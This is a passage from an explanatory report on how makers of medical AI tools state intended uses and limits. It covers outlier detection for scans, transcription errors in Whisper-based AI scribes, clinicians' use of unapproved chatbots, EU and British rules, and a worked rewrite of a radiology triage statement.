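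The German study suggests that IDx-DR checked neither the patient's age nor the camera there. Its patients were between 6 and 97 years old, and 2.3% of the cases involved a Zeiss camera, but the study attributes missing results only to missing or poor images. The version used in Germany returned four grades of disease instead of the American version's two results, so its written limits may have differed too.

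None of the four checks stops clinicians from using a tool in the wrong role, as when a stroke team treats the lack of an alert as a diagnosis, or for the wrong task, as when a doctor takes a negative retinopathy result to rule out glaucoma.

### Warning that a patient is unlike the training data

The first three checks cover only problems that someone anticipated. *Out-of-distribution detection*, which measures how much an image differs from the training data, could catch the rest. Without it, diagnostic software may return a probability even for an image unrelated to its task, as *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes.

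Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes turning this measure into a warning for each patient. Paragon, a health policy research organization, calls the tool Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a device analyzes a scan, separate software would compare the scan with the images the maker used to train and test the device. It would combine four measures:

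- the scan's similarity to the training images as a whole
- the share of training images that closely resemble it
- its similarity to the test images as a whole
- its similarity to the closest single test image

The test images would matter more, because the maker measured the device's accuracy on them. If the scan is an outlier, the doctor could choose not to use the device, ask for a second check of its result, or use the result with less confidence.

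Paragon's main argument for this approach is that demographic labels are a crude guide to how well a device will work for a particular patient. It may work well for a patient whose group was rare in the training data and badly for an unusual patient from a common group. The comparison would also detect differences caused by scanners and technicians, and the maker would not have to publish its training images. Paragon presents the tool as a voluntary alternative to mandatory certification by outside experts, which it considers too expensive for rural hospitals.

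The proposal has limits, several of which Paragon acknowledges. Nobody has established how different a scan must be to justify a warning. An outlier warning means that the device's training or testing included few images like this one, not that the device will fail. The proposal covers only images, so it would not help with a score like Epic's Deterioration Index. To protect the maker's trade secrets, the software would compare general visual features instead of the ones the device uses, so it could warn about a difference that does not affect the device or miss a subtle one that does.

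Recent tests suggest that unfamiliar images are easy to detect when they are obviously wrong, but much harder when they resemble the images a program is meant to read. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether an image is a brain MRI before classifying it. On 50 brain MRIs and 50 other images, including photographs and X-rays, the check was right 99% of the time. Its false-alarm rate was 2%, or one of the 50 MRIs, but with so few MRIs the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in ten. The test did not include brain CT scans or damaged MRIs, which are more likely than photographs to reach such a program by mistake.

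The harder task gives much worse results. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a detector on two collections of skin images and one of bowel tissue. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the detector accepted 74% of the unfamiliar images in one skin collection, 56% in the other, and 38% in the tissue collection. These are research collections, so the results may differ in a clinic.

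Such a detector would produce mostly false warnings if unfamiliar patients were rare. Suppose that 10 patients in every 1,000 are unlike the training data. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would give false warnings for about 50 of the other 990. At the detection rates in that study, it would catch between three and six of the 10. A doctor would therefore see more than 50 warnings, of which at most about one in 10 would be correct. At least four of the unfamiliar patients would get no warning.

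A false warning may do little harm in a hospital where a radiologist can look at the scan a few minutes later. In a clinic with no specialist, a second check means a referral, and the patient faces the same extra trip as the Thai patients whose photographs were rejected. Makers could find out whether the warnings justify these trips by first running the detector in a silent trial and comparing how often the device is wrong on flagged and unflagged patients. If the two error rates are similar, the warnings would take up time without making anyone safer.

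## General-purpose AI used in care despite warnings against it

An eye-screening program can reject a bad photograph because it does one job and its maker knows what a good photograph looks like. General-purpose AI isn't limited to one job. A speech recognizer turns any recording into text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions on almost any subject. The companies that make these systems warn against relying on them for medical decisions, but they have little control over what other companies build with them or what doctors type into them.

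### Whisper and its model card

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model that developers can download for free and build products on. The model card for a later version, *Whisper*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, names AI researchers as the main intended users. It recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges developers to test it thoroughly in their own setting first. It also acknowledges that nobody can restrict a released model to its "intended" uses.

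In the card, OpenAI also discloses the main defect, which is that a transcript may contain text that nobody spoke. This error is called a *hallucination*. OpenAI suspects that it happens because Whisper transcribes the sound while also predicting the next word from its general knowledge of language.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invents text. They took recorded interviews with 437 Americans, some with *aphasia*, a difficulty with language that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips averaging 10 seconds and ran each through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changes from one run to the next, so they checked by hand the clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had spoken.

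Whisper invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The team judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful because they added violence, made-up names or health conditions, or phrases that suggested a false source, such as "Thank you for watching!" In one clip, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added a "terror knife" and a number of killings.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips of speakers without it. On average, 41% of the length of the aphasia clips contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other clips, and clips with longer gaps tended to have more invented text. Whisper is therefore likely to do worse with patients whose illness slows their speech.

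At a rate of about 1% per clip, a 15-minute medical visit that behaved like 90 separate clips would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one invented passage. This is only a rough guide, because real products process visits differently. Recording length may explain why people who work with long recordings report much higher rates. One researcher found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

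Koenecke and colleagues probably undercounted how often Whisper invented text, because their method misses invented text that was identical in both runs. When they reran the 187 clips in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Speech recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same clips. But the team had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison can't show that the competitors never invent text on other recordings.

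Silence and background noise remain a problem for Whisper. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large-v3 version wrote text for 87% of clips that contained no speech. Adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. A doctor's visit is mostly speech, so neither figure is an error rate for medical notes.

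### Medical products built on Whisper

In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. The tool is an *AI scribe*, which records a visit and drafts the doctor's note. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The reporters did not identify a patient harmed by one of its notes, but they said such cases are hard to find because visits are confidential. Schellmann was also one of the researchers on the *Careless Whisper* study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

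Fox quotes OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. The company's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses by customers who use Whisper through OpenAI's servers, but the model card only recommends against those uses for people who download it. Hint Health, which sells software to doctors, had used Whisper through OpenAI's servers. Nabla retrained the model, so it presumably started from a downloaded copy. The copy on Hugging Face has an Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use in any field, including medicine.

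Nabla (2024) answered that Whisper's known weaknesses were the reason it had trained its own model on 7,000 hours of medical recordings. It described three safeguards:

- The transcript does not go straight into the patient's record. Another program writes a note from it.
- A language model splits the note into single facts and checks each against the transcript and what is known about the patient.
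- The doctor reviews the note soon after the visit, while the conversation is still fresh.

The company said that doctors had never reported invented text as a significant issue.

The automatic check compares the note with the transcript instead of the recording, so it can miss errors in the transcript itself. Whisper once added a nonexistent medication, "hyperactivated antibiotics", to a transcript. If a note repeated such an error, the check could accept it because it matched the transcript. Only the doctor could then catch the mistake, and Nabla's count of reported problems also depends on doctors catching them.

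Two days later, Nabla (2024) reported that three rounds of human review had found no invented text in its model's transcripts of the study's 187 clips. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's own Whisper already handled 175 of the 187 correctly by December 2023, and the clips came from interviews, not medical visits. A better test would use new recordings of patients who pause often, with background noise from a real clinic.

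Nabla deletes the recording of a visit unless the doctor chooses to keep it, the employer allows it and the patient agrees. The company argues that storing every recording would raise more privacy and ethical problems than it solved. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected to the deletion, telling the AP, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Both concerns are reasonable. A maker could keep the recording until the doctor signs the note and then delete it, although a patient who found a mistake weeks later would still have no recording to check the note against.

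Scribes' errors were still in the news in 2026. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the findings of Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who found that a medical letter mentioned a drug she had never taken.

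Better speech recognition would not prevent every such error. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test of three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then changed the decision aloud to a wrist brace. The scribe's note recorded the splint as applied.

### How the warning gets lost

The wording of Whisper's warning changes as the model passes from one company to the next.

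| Step | Reader | What the text conveys |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model card | Developers | Recommends against use in high-risk domains; may invent text |
| Microsoft's catalog | Business customers | Use "with caution in high-risk domains" |
| NVIDIA's listing | Business customers | "Ready for commercial use"; links to the original card |
| Nabla's product | Doctors | Review and edit the note before exporting it |
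| Finished note | Other doctors, the patient | Nothing about how the note was made |

Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large* (2025) advises caution with a use that OpenAI advises against. NVIDIA adds a disclaimer that AI output may be inaccurate, which applies to every model and so doesn't help a reader judge Whisper. Neither company hides OpenAI's model card, but a hospital manager buying a finished AI scribe has no particular reason to look for it.

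*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Whisper's defects can also spread to other models. Developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on transcripts that Whisper had written, and most of the training transcripts for OpenAI's large-v3 came from the previous version of Whisper. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a buyer that it doesn't use Whisper, even if its model learned from Whisper's mistakes.

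Repeating OpenAI's sentence at every step would not solve this. A hospital that read "not for high-risk domains" on a scribe would not know whether to stop using it. It is also debatable whether drafting a note counts as a decision-making context, though another doctor may later choose a treatment based on that note. Nabla could fairly argue that retraining the model on medical speech did some of what the card asked for. It would be more useful to pass on a description of the defect (invented text, especially around pauses) and the maker's results from testing the finished product for it.

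### Chatbots that hospitals have not approved

Hospitals choose which AI scribe to use, but clinicians can open a chatbot without any review by the hospital. Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed staff and medical students at a university hospital and medical college in Tucson, Arizona, in May and June 2026. The institutions provided only one AI tool, for writing notes. Of the 44 people who completed the survey, 43 had used other AI tools for work in the previous six months.

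More than 60% of respondents had used AI to write emails or draft letters and reports, and 59% had used it to search or summarize research. Some, mostly those who spent more of their time on patient care, had used it for diagnosis and clinical decisions. Twenty-eight had used chatbots, and 28 had used tools made for diagnosis or decision support, such as OpenEvidence.

The 98% figure is weak evidence about clinicians in general, because only about 2.2% of the roughly 2,000 people invited took part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The survey did not ask which tools people used for which tasks, so we don't know how many asked a chatbot for a diagnosis. Pungitore and Mosier also did not assess whether the use was appropriate, and asking a chatbot to list rare causes of a symptom and then checking each one is very different from copying its first answer into a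 treatment plan.

A Swedish survey had a much higher response rate, about 64%. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson and Holmén, 2026) analyzed what the 357 responding physicians wrote about unauthorized AI in the winter of 2023–24. Some used it for second opinions, for instance on rare cases, and others used it for paperwork. The physicians said it made up for gaps in their hospitals' own systems. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so physicians probably have stronger reasons to use them now.

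Other recent surveys suggest that AI use is widespread, but they are harder to interpret. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey that found physicians' use of AI, including for clinical decisions, had surged during the year. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of healthcare organizations at least sometimes deploy AI without formal approval from their IT department. That survey came from Imprivata, which sells security software and benefits from concern about unapproved AI.

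### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI's rules on medical use have changed several times. An earlier policy, quoted in Mondaq's *OpenAI's ChatGPT API*, barred developers from using its models to diagnose or treat serious conditions. By October 2025, nobody could use its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. OpenAI said this was not a new restriction, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. The version in force since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), applies the ban to people "building or offering" tools that give such advice to others.

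| Text | Who it addresses | Medical limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies, November 2026 | Everyone, including developers | No tools that give others tailored medical advice without a licensed professional; human review of high-stakes medical actions |
| ChatGPT Health | The public | "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Hospitals and clinicians | Verify the output; do not rely mainly on it; no medical images, ECG waveforms or genomic sequences |
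| Claude for Healthcare (Anthropic) | The public, for its consumer features | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment |

The policies do not prohibit most of what the Tucson clinicians reported. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a patient is a licensed professional, and the current ban no longer covers patients who ask about their own symptoms. The doctor's use is unapproved because of the hospital's rules. In the European Union, device law also matters, because chatbots such as ChatGPT have not gone through the assessment it requires of AI tools for clinical use.

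The products that carry these disclaimers also invite medical questions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* offers to connect users' medical records to the chatbot and help them understand test results, and reports that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness every week. According to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*, the marketing showed users asking how to relieve symptoms and examine scans. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a comparison by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, finds that the terms for both ChatGPT Health and Claude disclaim liability for the accuracy of health information. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way to shift liability to users.

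The models still answer medical questions despite these texts. After the October 2025 change led to rumors that ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported that the chatbot's behavior had not changed. There are good reasons to answer, since refusing every medical question would also turn away people who want to understand a test result or prepare for an appointment. But if a product answers questions that its terms call unintended, users will reasonably infer its purpose from the answers.

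American regulators can consider how a maker promotes its product despite a disclaimer, as the FDA did with iRhythm, which makes heart monitors. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that ChatGPT Health could count as a medical device if even one of its functions is intended for diagnosis or prevention. Medical intent would be harder to show for a chatbot than for a heart monitor, because people can ask the same chatbot about a recipe or about chest pain.

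### Why a single statement cannot cover a chatbot

A sensitivity figure applies to a particular condition in a particular group of patients. A chatbot's users may ask about one disease and then about a different disease in a patient of a different age. OpenAI therefore could not write "tested on adults with diabetes" for ChatGPT, as the maker of IDx-DR could for its product. A provider can publish results on medical exam questions or test cases, but these would not show how the model handles the incomplete description a tired doctor types on a night shift.

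Providers therefore write warnings so broad that they give little guidance on any particular use. "Not intended for diagnosis" applies equally to a list of possible causes and to a decision to send a patient home. The clause on images and ECGs in OpenAI's *Service terms* is more useful because it names specific inputs. Its wording is close to the US legal test for decision-support software that the FDA does not regulate as a device. By contrast, OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* states that its services are not intended for use as a medical device.

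The model can also change without the hospital doing anything. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a provider's new version can change how a product behaves even if the product's own code stays the same. Test results from March may therefore no longer apply in June.

### Statements for one task at a time

Because a general-purpose model has no single task to test, Zhou suggests that a company building one into its software declare what the feature is for, then test whether it stays within that purpose. For example, if an assistant in a clinical research program is meant to answer questions about the program's settings, testers would ask it for a diagnosis and check that it refuses or redirects them. If it did so for all 200 test questions, its true failure rate on similar questions would probably be below 1.5%. The test would not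 cover questions the testers did not think of, but a hospital could compare the result with that of a competing product.

The same approach could work for the tasks that clinicians already give to AI.

| Task | What to measure | What the statement could tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and emails | Mistakes staff correct before sending | Read it before sending. |
| Visit notes | Invented, missing or changed facts per note, by type of patient | Tested on adult visits in English. May invent text during pauses. Check drugs, doses and diagnoses. |
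| Searching research | Share of cited papers that exist and support the claim | Open any paper you plan to rely on. |
| Possible diagnoses | How often the right one is on the list, by age and condition | Use it to add possibilities, never to rule one out. |
| Scans and ECGs | Whether the tool rejects these files | The assistant does not accept these files. |

The maker of a scribe should write the line on visit notes, since it controls the speech model, the summary and the recording. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) proposes a way to do this assessment for one task, summarizing medical text. Pimenta works at the scribe maker Tortus. For a general chatbot, the hospital is better placed to write the lines, because it knows its patients and which tasks its staff want help with. It could also block image uploads in the version it provides,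 so the last row would not depend on anyone reading it.

No hospital can test AI on every task its staff might use it for. In the Tucson survey, at least one person had used AI for every task on the list. A hospital could start with tasks where a mistake could reach a patient and let staff use their own judgment on emails. Small hospitals might not have enough staff to do even that, but they could share test cases. Whoever runs the tests would have to repeat them whenever the provider changed the model, as with Watson, so a hospital would want a contract that gave it advance notice or let it stay on one version for a while.

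A more serious problem is that a hospital's statement appears only in the hospital's tool, so a doctor using a personal account on a phone would never see it. Petersson and Holmén argue against relying on prohibition alone, because physicians turn to unauthorized tools to meet real needs. An approved chatbot that met those needs might bring doctors back to a tool whose limits the hospital could show them. No study described here has tested this. A hospital could compare how often staff open outside chatbots on its network before and after introducing its own, although it would miss what they do on their phones.

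## The intended-use statements of 139 European radiology products

A hospital that wants to write limits for its own chatbot has few good examples to copy. European makers of radiology software have written intended-use statements for years, because they need one to get the *CE mark*, which is required to sell a medical device in the European Union. Few of them publish the text, so for *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024), van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues asked vendors for it and checked what it contained.

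### How the researchers scored the statements

The team worked from AIforRadiology.com, a public list of radiology AI products with a CE mark. In March 2022 it asked all 87 vendors on the list to submit or confirm an intended-use statement for each product. It added new products until late September, for a total of 203. The team then excluded 46 products whose vendors did not reply about them, 14 of the 15 products for which one vendor had used the same statement, three discontinued products, and one duplicate, which left 139.

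European device law defines intended purpose but does not list what a statement of it must contain, so the researchers took six items from international standards. Three researchers scored the same 30 statements, settled their disagreements and divided up the rest. Most of the products (107 of 139) had certificates under a directive that a new regulation replaced in May 2021.

| Item | All products (139) | Old directive (107) | New regulation (32) | Triage products (18) |
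|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | 83% | 82% | 84% | 94% |
| Operating principle (input, output, how to use the result) | 83% | 87% | 72% | 100% |
| Medical indication | 64% | 67% | 53% | 94% |
| User | 58% | 54% | 72% | 94% |
| Patient population | 21% | 18% | 31% | 11% |
| Use environment | 17% | 17% | 19% | 17% |

Only seven statements had all six items, and 78 had three or fewer. Vendors mostly described what the software does. Just 29 statements named the patients, and 24 named the environment, such as a screening program. The environment matters because software designed for screening may be unsafe on a hospital ward.

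Triage products scored highest of any product type on four items but lowest on patient population, which only two of the 18 statements specified. Under the other 16, a hospital could either send children's scans to the software or exclude them without departing from the text.

Intended-use statements for products certified under the new regulation named the patients and users more often than those for products with older certificates, but named the condition and the operating principle less often. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since only 32 products had the new certificates. Only six of the 32 statements named the environment, so at most six were complete.

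The researchers counted an item as present even when the wording was unclear. Their example of a stated patient population mentions only the screening mammograms of "the female population" and gives no ages. Even a complete statement can leave a buyer with questions. One of the seven covers software that uses a brain MRI to estimate a person's risk of having or developing Alzheimer's dementia within 24 months. It names the specialists who may use the result and requires a neurologist's recommendation, but it gives no age range, no accuracy figure and no description of the people the software was tested on.

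### How reliable the counts are

The 46 products without a reply can't change the main result. Even if all of them had complete statements, the share would rise only from 5% to 29%. A bigger limitation is that some vendors may have sent a shortened version and kept the rest in a manual. The study therefore measures what vendors gave to a website that hospitals can consult when choosing a product, which may be less than their customers receive.

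*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored only the medical task, the type of image and the output, so a product could pass without naming its patients, users or care environment. Results were much better on this narrower measure, with 11 of 14 CE-marked radiology products having full public information about their intended use. Nobody appears to have repeated the six-item count since 2022, and the statements may have improved.

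### Disclaimers that contradict the product

Of the 139 statements, 56 contained a disclaimer, and 13 of these disclaimers contradicted the maker's claims for the product. In seven of the 13, the makers told users to "act per the standard of care", and in six they described the software as "not for diagnostic use", although in the same statements they offered help with diagnosis, triage or risk scoring.

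One of these products lists suspected findings on a chest X-ray and shows where they are. Its disclaimer rules out using it as a diagnostic device or to help plan a patient's care. If the tool marks a shadow that a radiologist had overlooked and she orders a CT scan, she has broken the disclaimer by acting on the tool's output. To comply, she would have to ignore that output, and then her hospital would have no reason to buy the product.

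Makers may still see advantages in such text. It shifts responsibility to the doctor, who may be liable if misuse harms a patient. A device's intended purpose also helps determine its risk class and the evidence it needs, so a maker has a motive to say that its product is not for diagnosis.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, discussed such disclaimers for products using large language models at a February 2026 workshop with people from industry, clinical practice and academia. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is a summary and not agency policy, participants thought that simple disclaimers were insufficient and that a product's function and risk should decide whether it counts as a medical device. They also warned against names such as "Clinical Companion" for tools without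 a clinical purpose, since users may trust the name over the disclaimer.

### What European law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation takes a device's intended purpose from its label, instructions, clinical evaluation and sales materials, which also count in the United States. The regulation's annex on technical documentation gives more detail on what the intended purpose should cover, so a maker that publishes a one-line statement may have described the intended patients more fully in the file it prepared for its assessors.

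The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add further duties. It treats AI medical devices as high-risk systems if they need outside assessment. The political agreement behind this year's amendments kept them in that category, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The Act's definition of intended purpose, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes the "specific context and conditions of use". The Act also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. An example is a stroke team that takes the absence of an alert to mean that a scan is clear.

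Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk system must give:

- its intended purpose
- the accuracy its maker measured, and known circumstances that could change it
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health or safety at risk
- "when appropriate", its performance in specific groups of people and the input data it needs

The phrase "when appropriate" gives makers some room to omit the information about patients that most of the radiology statements lacked. An explanatory passage in the Act, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the instructions should educate users about "intended and precluded uses", which supports naming out-of-scope uses as well as the intended one.

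The Act also places duties on *deployers*, the organizations that use a system, such as hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must take measures to follow the system's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's intended purpose. They must also monitor the system, and if using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities.

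Intended-use statements will then bind European hospitals more than American ones, since American law lets doctors use a device for any condition. But European hospitals only have to follow the written instructions, so if those specify only "radiographs", a hospital can run the software on radiographs of newborns' hips and still comply.

Anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*. A company that turned a general chatbot into a diagnostic product might be in this position. CERRE's policy paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) argues that the extent of these duties still needs clarifying.

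The original maker must help the new one, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), exempts makers who have clearly specified that others are not to change their system into a high-risk one. A single sentence can thus relieve a chatbot company of the duty to share what it knows about its product's failures, even if some customers ignore it.

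The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028, because the amendment delayed them by a year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

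The Act will cover a system that was already on the market by the 2028 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, so the deadline for older systems intended for public hospitals may depend on whether those hospitals count as public authorities. By August 2027 the European Commission must decide which of the Act's requirements to limit because device law already provides equal protection. It can limit the rules on instructions and on changes of purpose, but the amendment does not let it limit deployers' duties on this basis. A separate proposal from December 2025, which Taylor Wessing describes, would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

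### British advice on writing a statement

Britain has its own device law, and its regulator, the MHRA, gives more practical advice on wording. *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) asks makers of medical software to describe the patients, the users, the environment (including other equipment), and what the software does and how its result affects care. If a maker does not fully define the patients, the MHRA assumes the largest possible group and expects evidence for all of it.

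The guidance describes four common faults. Some statements are vague. Some products bundle several unrelated functions, such as scores for sepsis and cardiac arrest in one triage product, and then need evidence for each function. Others gain new functions through updates until the original purpose no longer describes them. In other cases, the purpose is precise but the evidence comes from different patients or users.

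The MHRA rewrites one vague statement as an illustration. The original describes software for "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes", although its maker had trained it only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The new version names trained optometrists as users, early retinopathy in that age group as the target, and the compatible scanners, and gives a minimum sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 88%. It is far better, but it would be more useful if it also explicitly excluded people with type 1 diabetes, as the MHRA advises makers in this situation to do, and told the optometrist what to do with a patient of 75.

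### Rewriting a one-line statement

The shortest statement that van Leeuwen and colleagues quote describes "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". It includes only one of the six items, the operating principle. Under the MHRA's assumption, it would cover every X-ray of every patient.

The study does not name the product, so the details that follow are fictional. Suppose that the maker tested the software on 1,200 chest X-rays of adults from the emergency departments of three hospitals, and that 100 of them showed a collapsed lung. The software flagged 86 of the 100, along with 77 of the other 1,100. A statement with all six items might then read:

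> Radiologists in hospital emergency departments can use this software to decide which adult chest X-rays to read first. It checks each X-ray for signs of a collapsed lung, moves suspect X-rays up the reading list and outlines the suspected area.

This rules out using the software on children, on hand X-rays, or to find broken ribs. A doctor could still send home a patient whose X-ray it did not flag, and a hospital could still use it on adults unlike those in the test. The lines added below deal with these two cases.

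| Added line | Evidence in the fictional test | Misuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| For ages 18 to 75. | Only 6 of the 100 collapsed lungs were in people over 75 | Relying on it in very old patients |
| Only for X-rays taken standing, on machines from makers A and B. | The test included no others | Running it on intensive-care patients X-rayed in bed |
| Does not look for any other disease. | The maker checked the results only for collapsed lungs | Taking an unflagged X-ray to be normal when it shows pneumonia |
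| Missed 14 of 100 collapsed lungs. Never send a patient home because there is no flag. | 86 of 100 flagged | Acting before the radiologist has read the X-ray |
| Not for patients who already have a chest drain. | The test left them out | Using it to check whether treatment has worked |
| Do not use the outline to confirm a diagnosis. | Nobody tested whether the outline makes radiologists more accurate | Treating triage output as a finding |
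| If a patient is outside these limits, do not run the software. Mark the X-ray "not analyzed" and read it with the flagged ones. | None needed | Mistaking a missing flag for a clear result; leaving excluded patients at the back of the queue |

The oldest patient in the test might have been 90, but the test included only six collapsed lungs in people over 75. Even if the software had caught all six, its true sensitivity at those ages could plausibly be as low as about 60%. A maker should therefore set the limit at the age above which there are too few cases to estimate sensitivity well, which is usually well inside the range of ages in the test.

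The line about standing patients is there because escaped air in the chest is much harder to see when a patient lies flat. It spreads across the front of the chest instead of collecting at the top, where it leaves a visible edge. A doctor who knows this would be cautious even without the line, but the technician who connects the software to the hospital's machines may not know it.

The line about the outline shows that the original sentence wrongly combined two jobs. "Prioritization" is triage, which the fictional test supports. "Emphasis of abnormalities" is help with diagnosis, and a careful maker would remove the outlines until it had tested whether they help radiologists.

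Seven extra lines are too many for a doctor to read on a night shift. The full text is for the people who buy and configure the software, and they could turn several of its lines into automatic checks of the patient's record and the image file. The warning about sending patients home should appear on the screen beside the result.

The disclaimer "Act per the standard of care" would not rule out any of the misuses in the table, because it does not identify a patient, a task or an action to avoid. In a department where everyone acts on the flags, acting on them is the usual standard. Two doctors might each see a breathless patient whose X-ray has no flag. One waits for the radiologist, while the other examines the patient, finds nothing alarming and sends him home. Both believe that they have given proper care, and neither would find a reason in the disclaimer to think otherwise.

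The American rule that triage software must leave every scan in the radiologist's queue gives more protection, because it does not depend on how a doctor interprets a phrase.

The MHRA suggests asking whether an intended purpose makes claims that a maker can test. Disclaimers could be checked in a similar way, by asking whether someone reading the patient's file afterwards could tell if the user had broken the rule. A reviewer could tell from the image whether a user had followed "only for X-rays taken standing", but to check "act per the standard of care", they would first have to decide what the standard was.

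### Why makers prefer broad wording

A maker that published the longer statement might lose sales to a competitor whose statement covered chest X-rays in general. A hospital with many elderly patients, for example, might not want software whose intended use stops at age 75. The MHRA acknowledges that broad wording can also reflect uncertainty about a product's clinical or commercial development.

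Narrow wording also makes each later extension a separate project. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* advises makers that a purpose is probably unsuitable if they can't produce clinical evidence for it. Under related NHS guidance, a changed statement needs updated evidence and, for some devices, a review by an approved body, an outside organization that assesses devices. To add people over 75, the fictional maker would have to find enough of them with a collapsed lung, test the software again and possibly wait for a review.

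In an example from the MHRA, a company offers software to help family doctors detect gallbladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. Its test images came from specialists at one leading center who used one type of machine. The patients were aged 43 to 79, and more than 80% were women. The company has to test the software with family doctors and narrow the intended age range to 45 to 75, and authorization comes after a two-year delay. The company plans another study to add younger adults.

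In principle, a maker that chooses broad wording needs evidence for everyone the wording covers, but that depends on assessors enforcing the rule. All 139 products in the European study had a CE mark, and 110 of them had statements that named no patient population. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021), an earlier count from the same product list, found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 products. Makers may have had unpublished evidence, but hospitals could not check it.

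Technical limits face the same commercial pressure. Participants in the MHRA's 2026 workshop wanted makers to build in restrictions, such as confining a chatbot to its approved tasks, but noted that these could make a product less attractive. Patients might turn to general chatbots without such restrictions. To address this, participants said unregulated chatbots should stop giving medical advice, which seems unlikely given how many people already ask for it.

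Narrow limits can also deny patients a tool that would have worked for them, as with children's scans. From 2028, a European hospital that ignored such a limit to help its patients might breach its duty to follow the tool's instructions.

A maker could reduce this conflict by separating the patients it offers the software for from the patients it has tested it on. The age line might then read:

> This software is for use on adults. We tested it mainly on patients aged 18 to 75, and had too few patients over 75 to know how often it misses a collapsed lung in them.

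The maker keeps its market, and a hospital with many elderly patients knows what to test for itself. A regulator might still object, since the MHRA wants the evidence to cover the whole intended population. But the MHRA accepts evidence that can reasonably generalize, so a maker could try to argue that an 80-year-old's chest is similar enough to a 70-year-old's, though it could not argue the same for a newborn's.

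## The US rule that required model cards in health-record software, and its repeal

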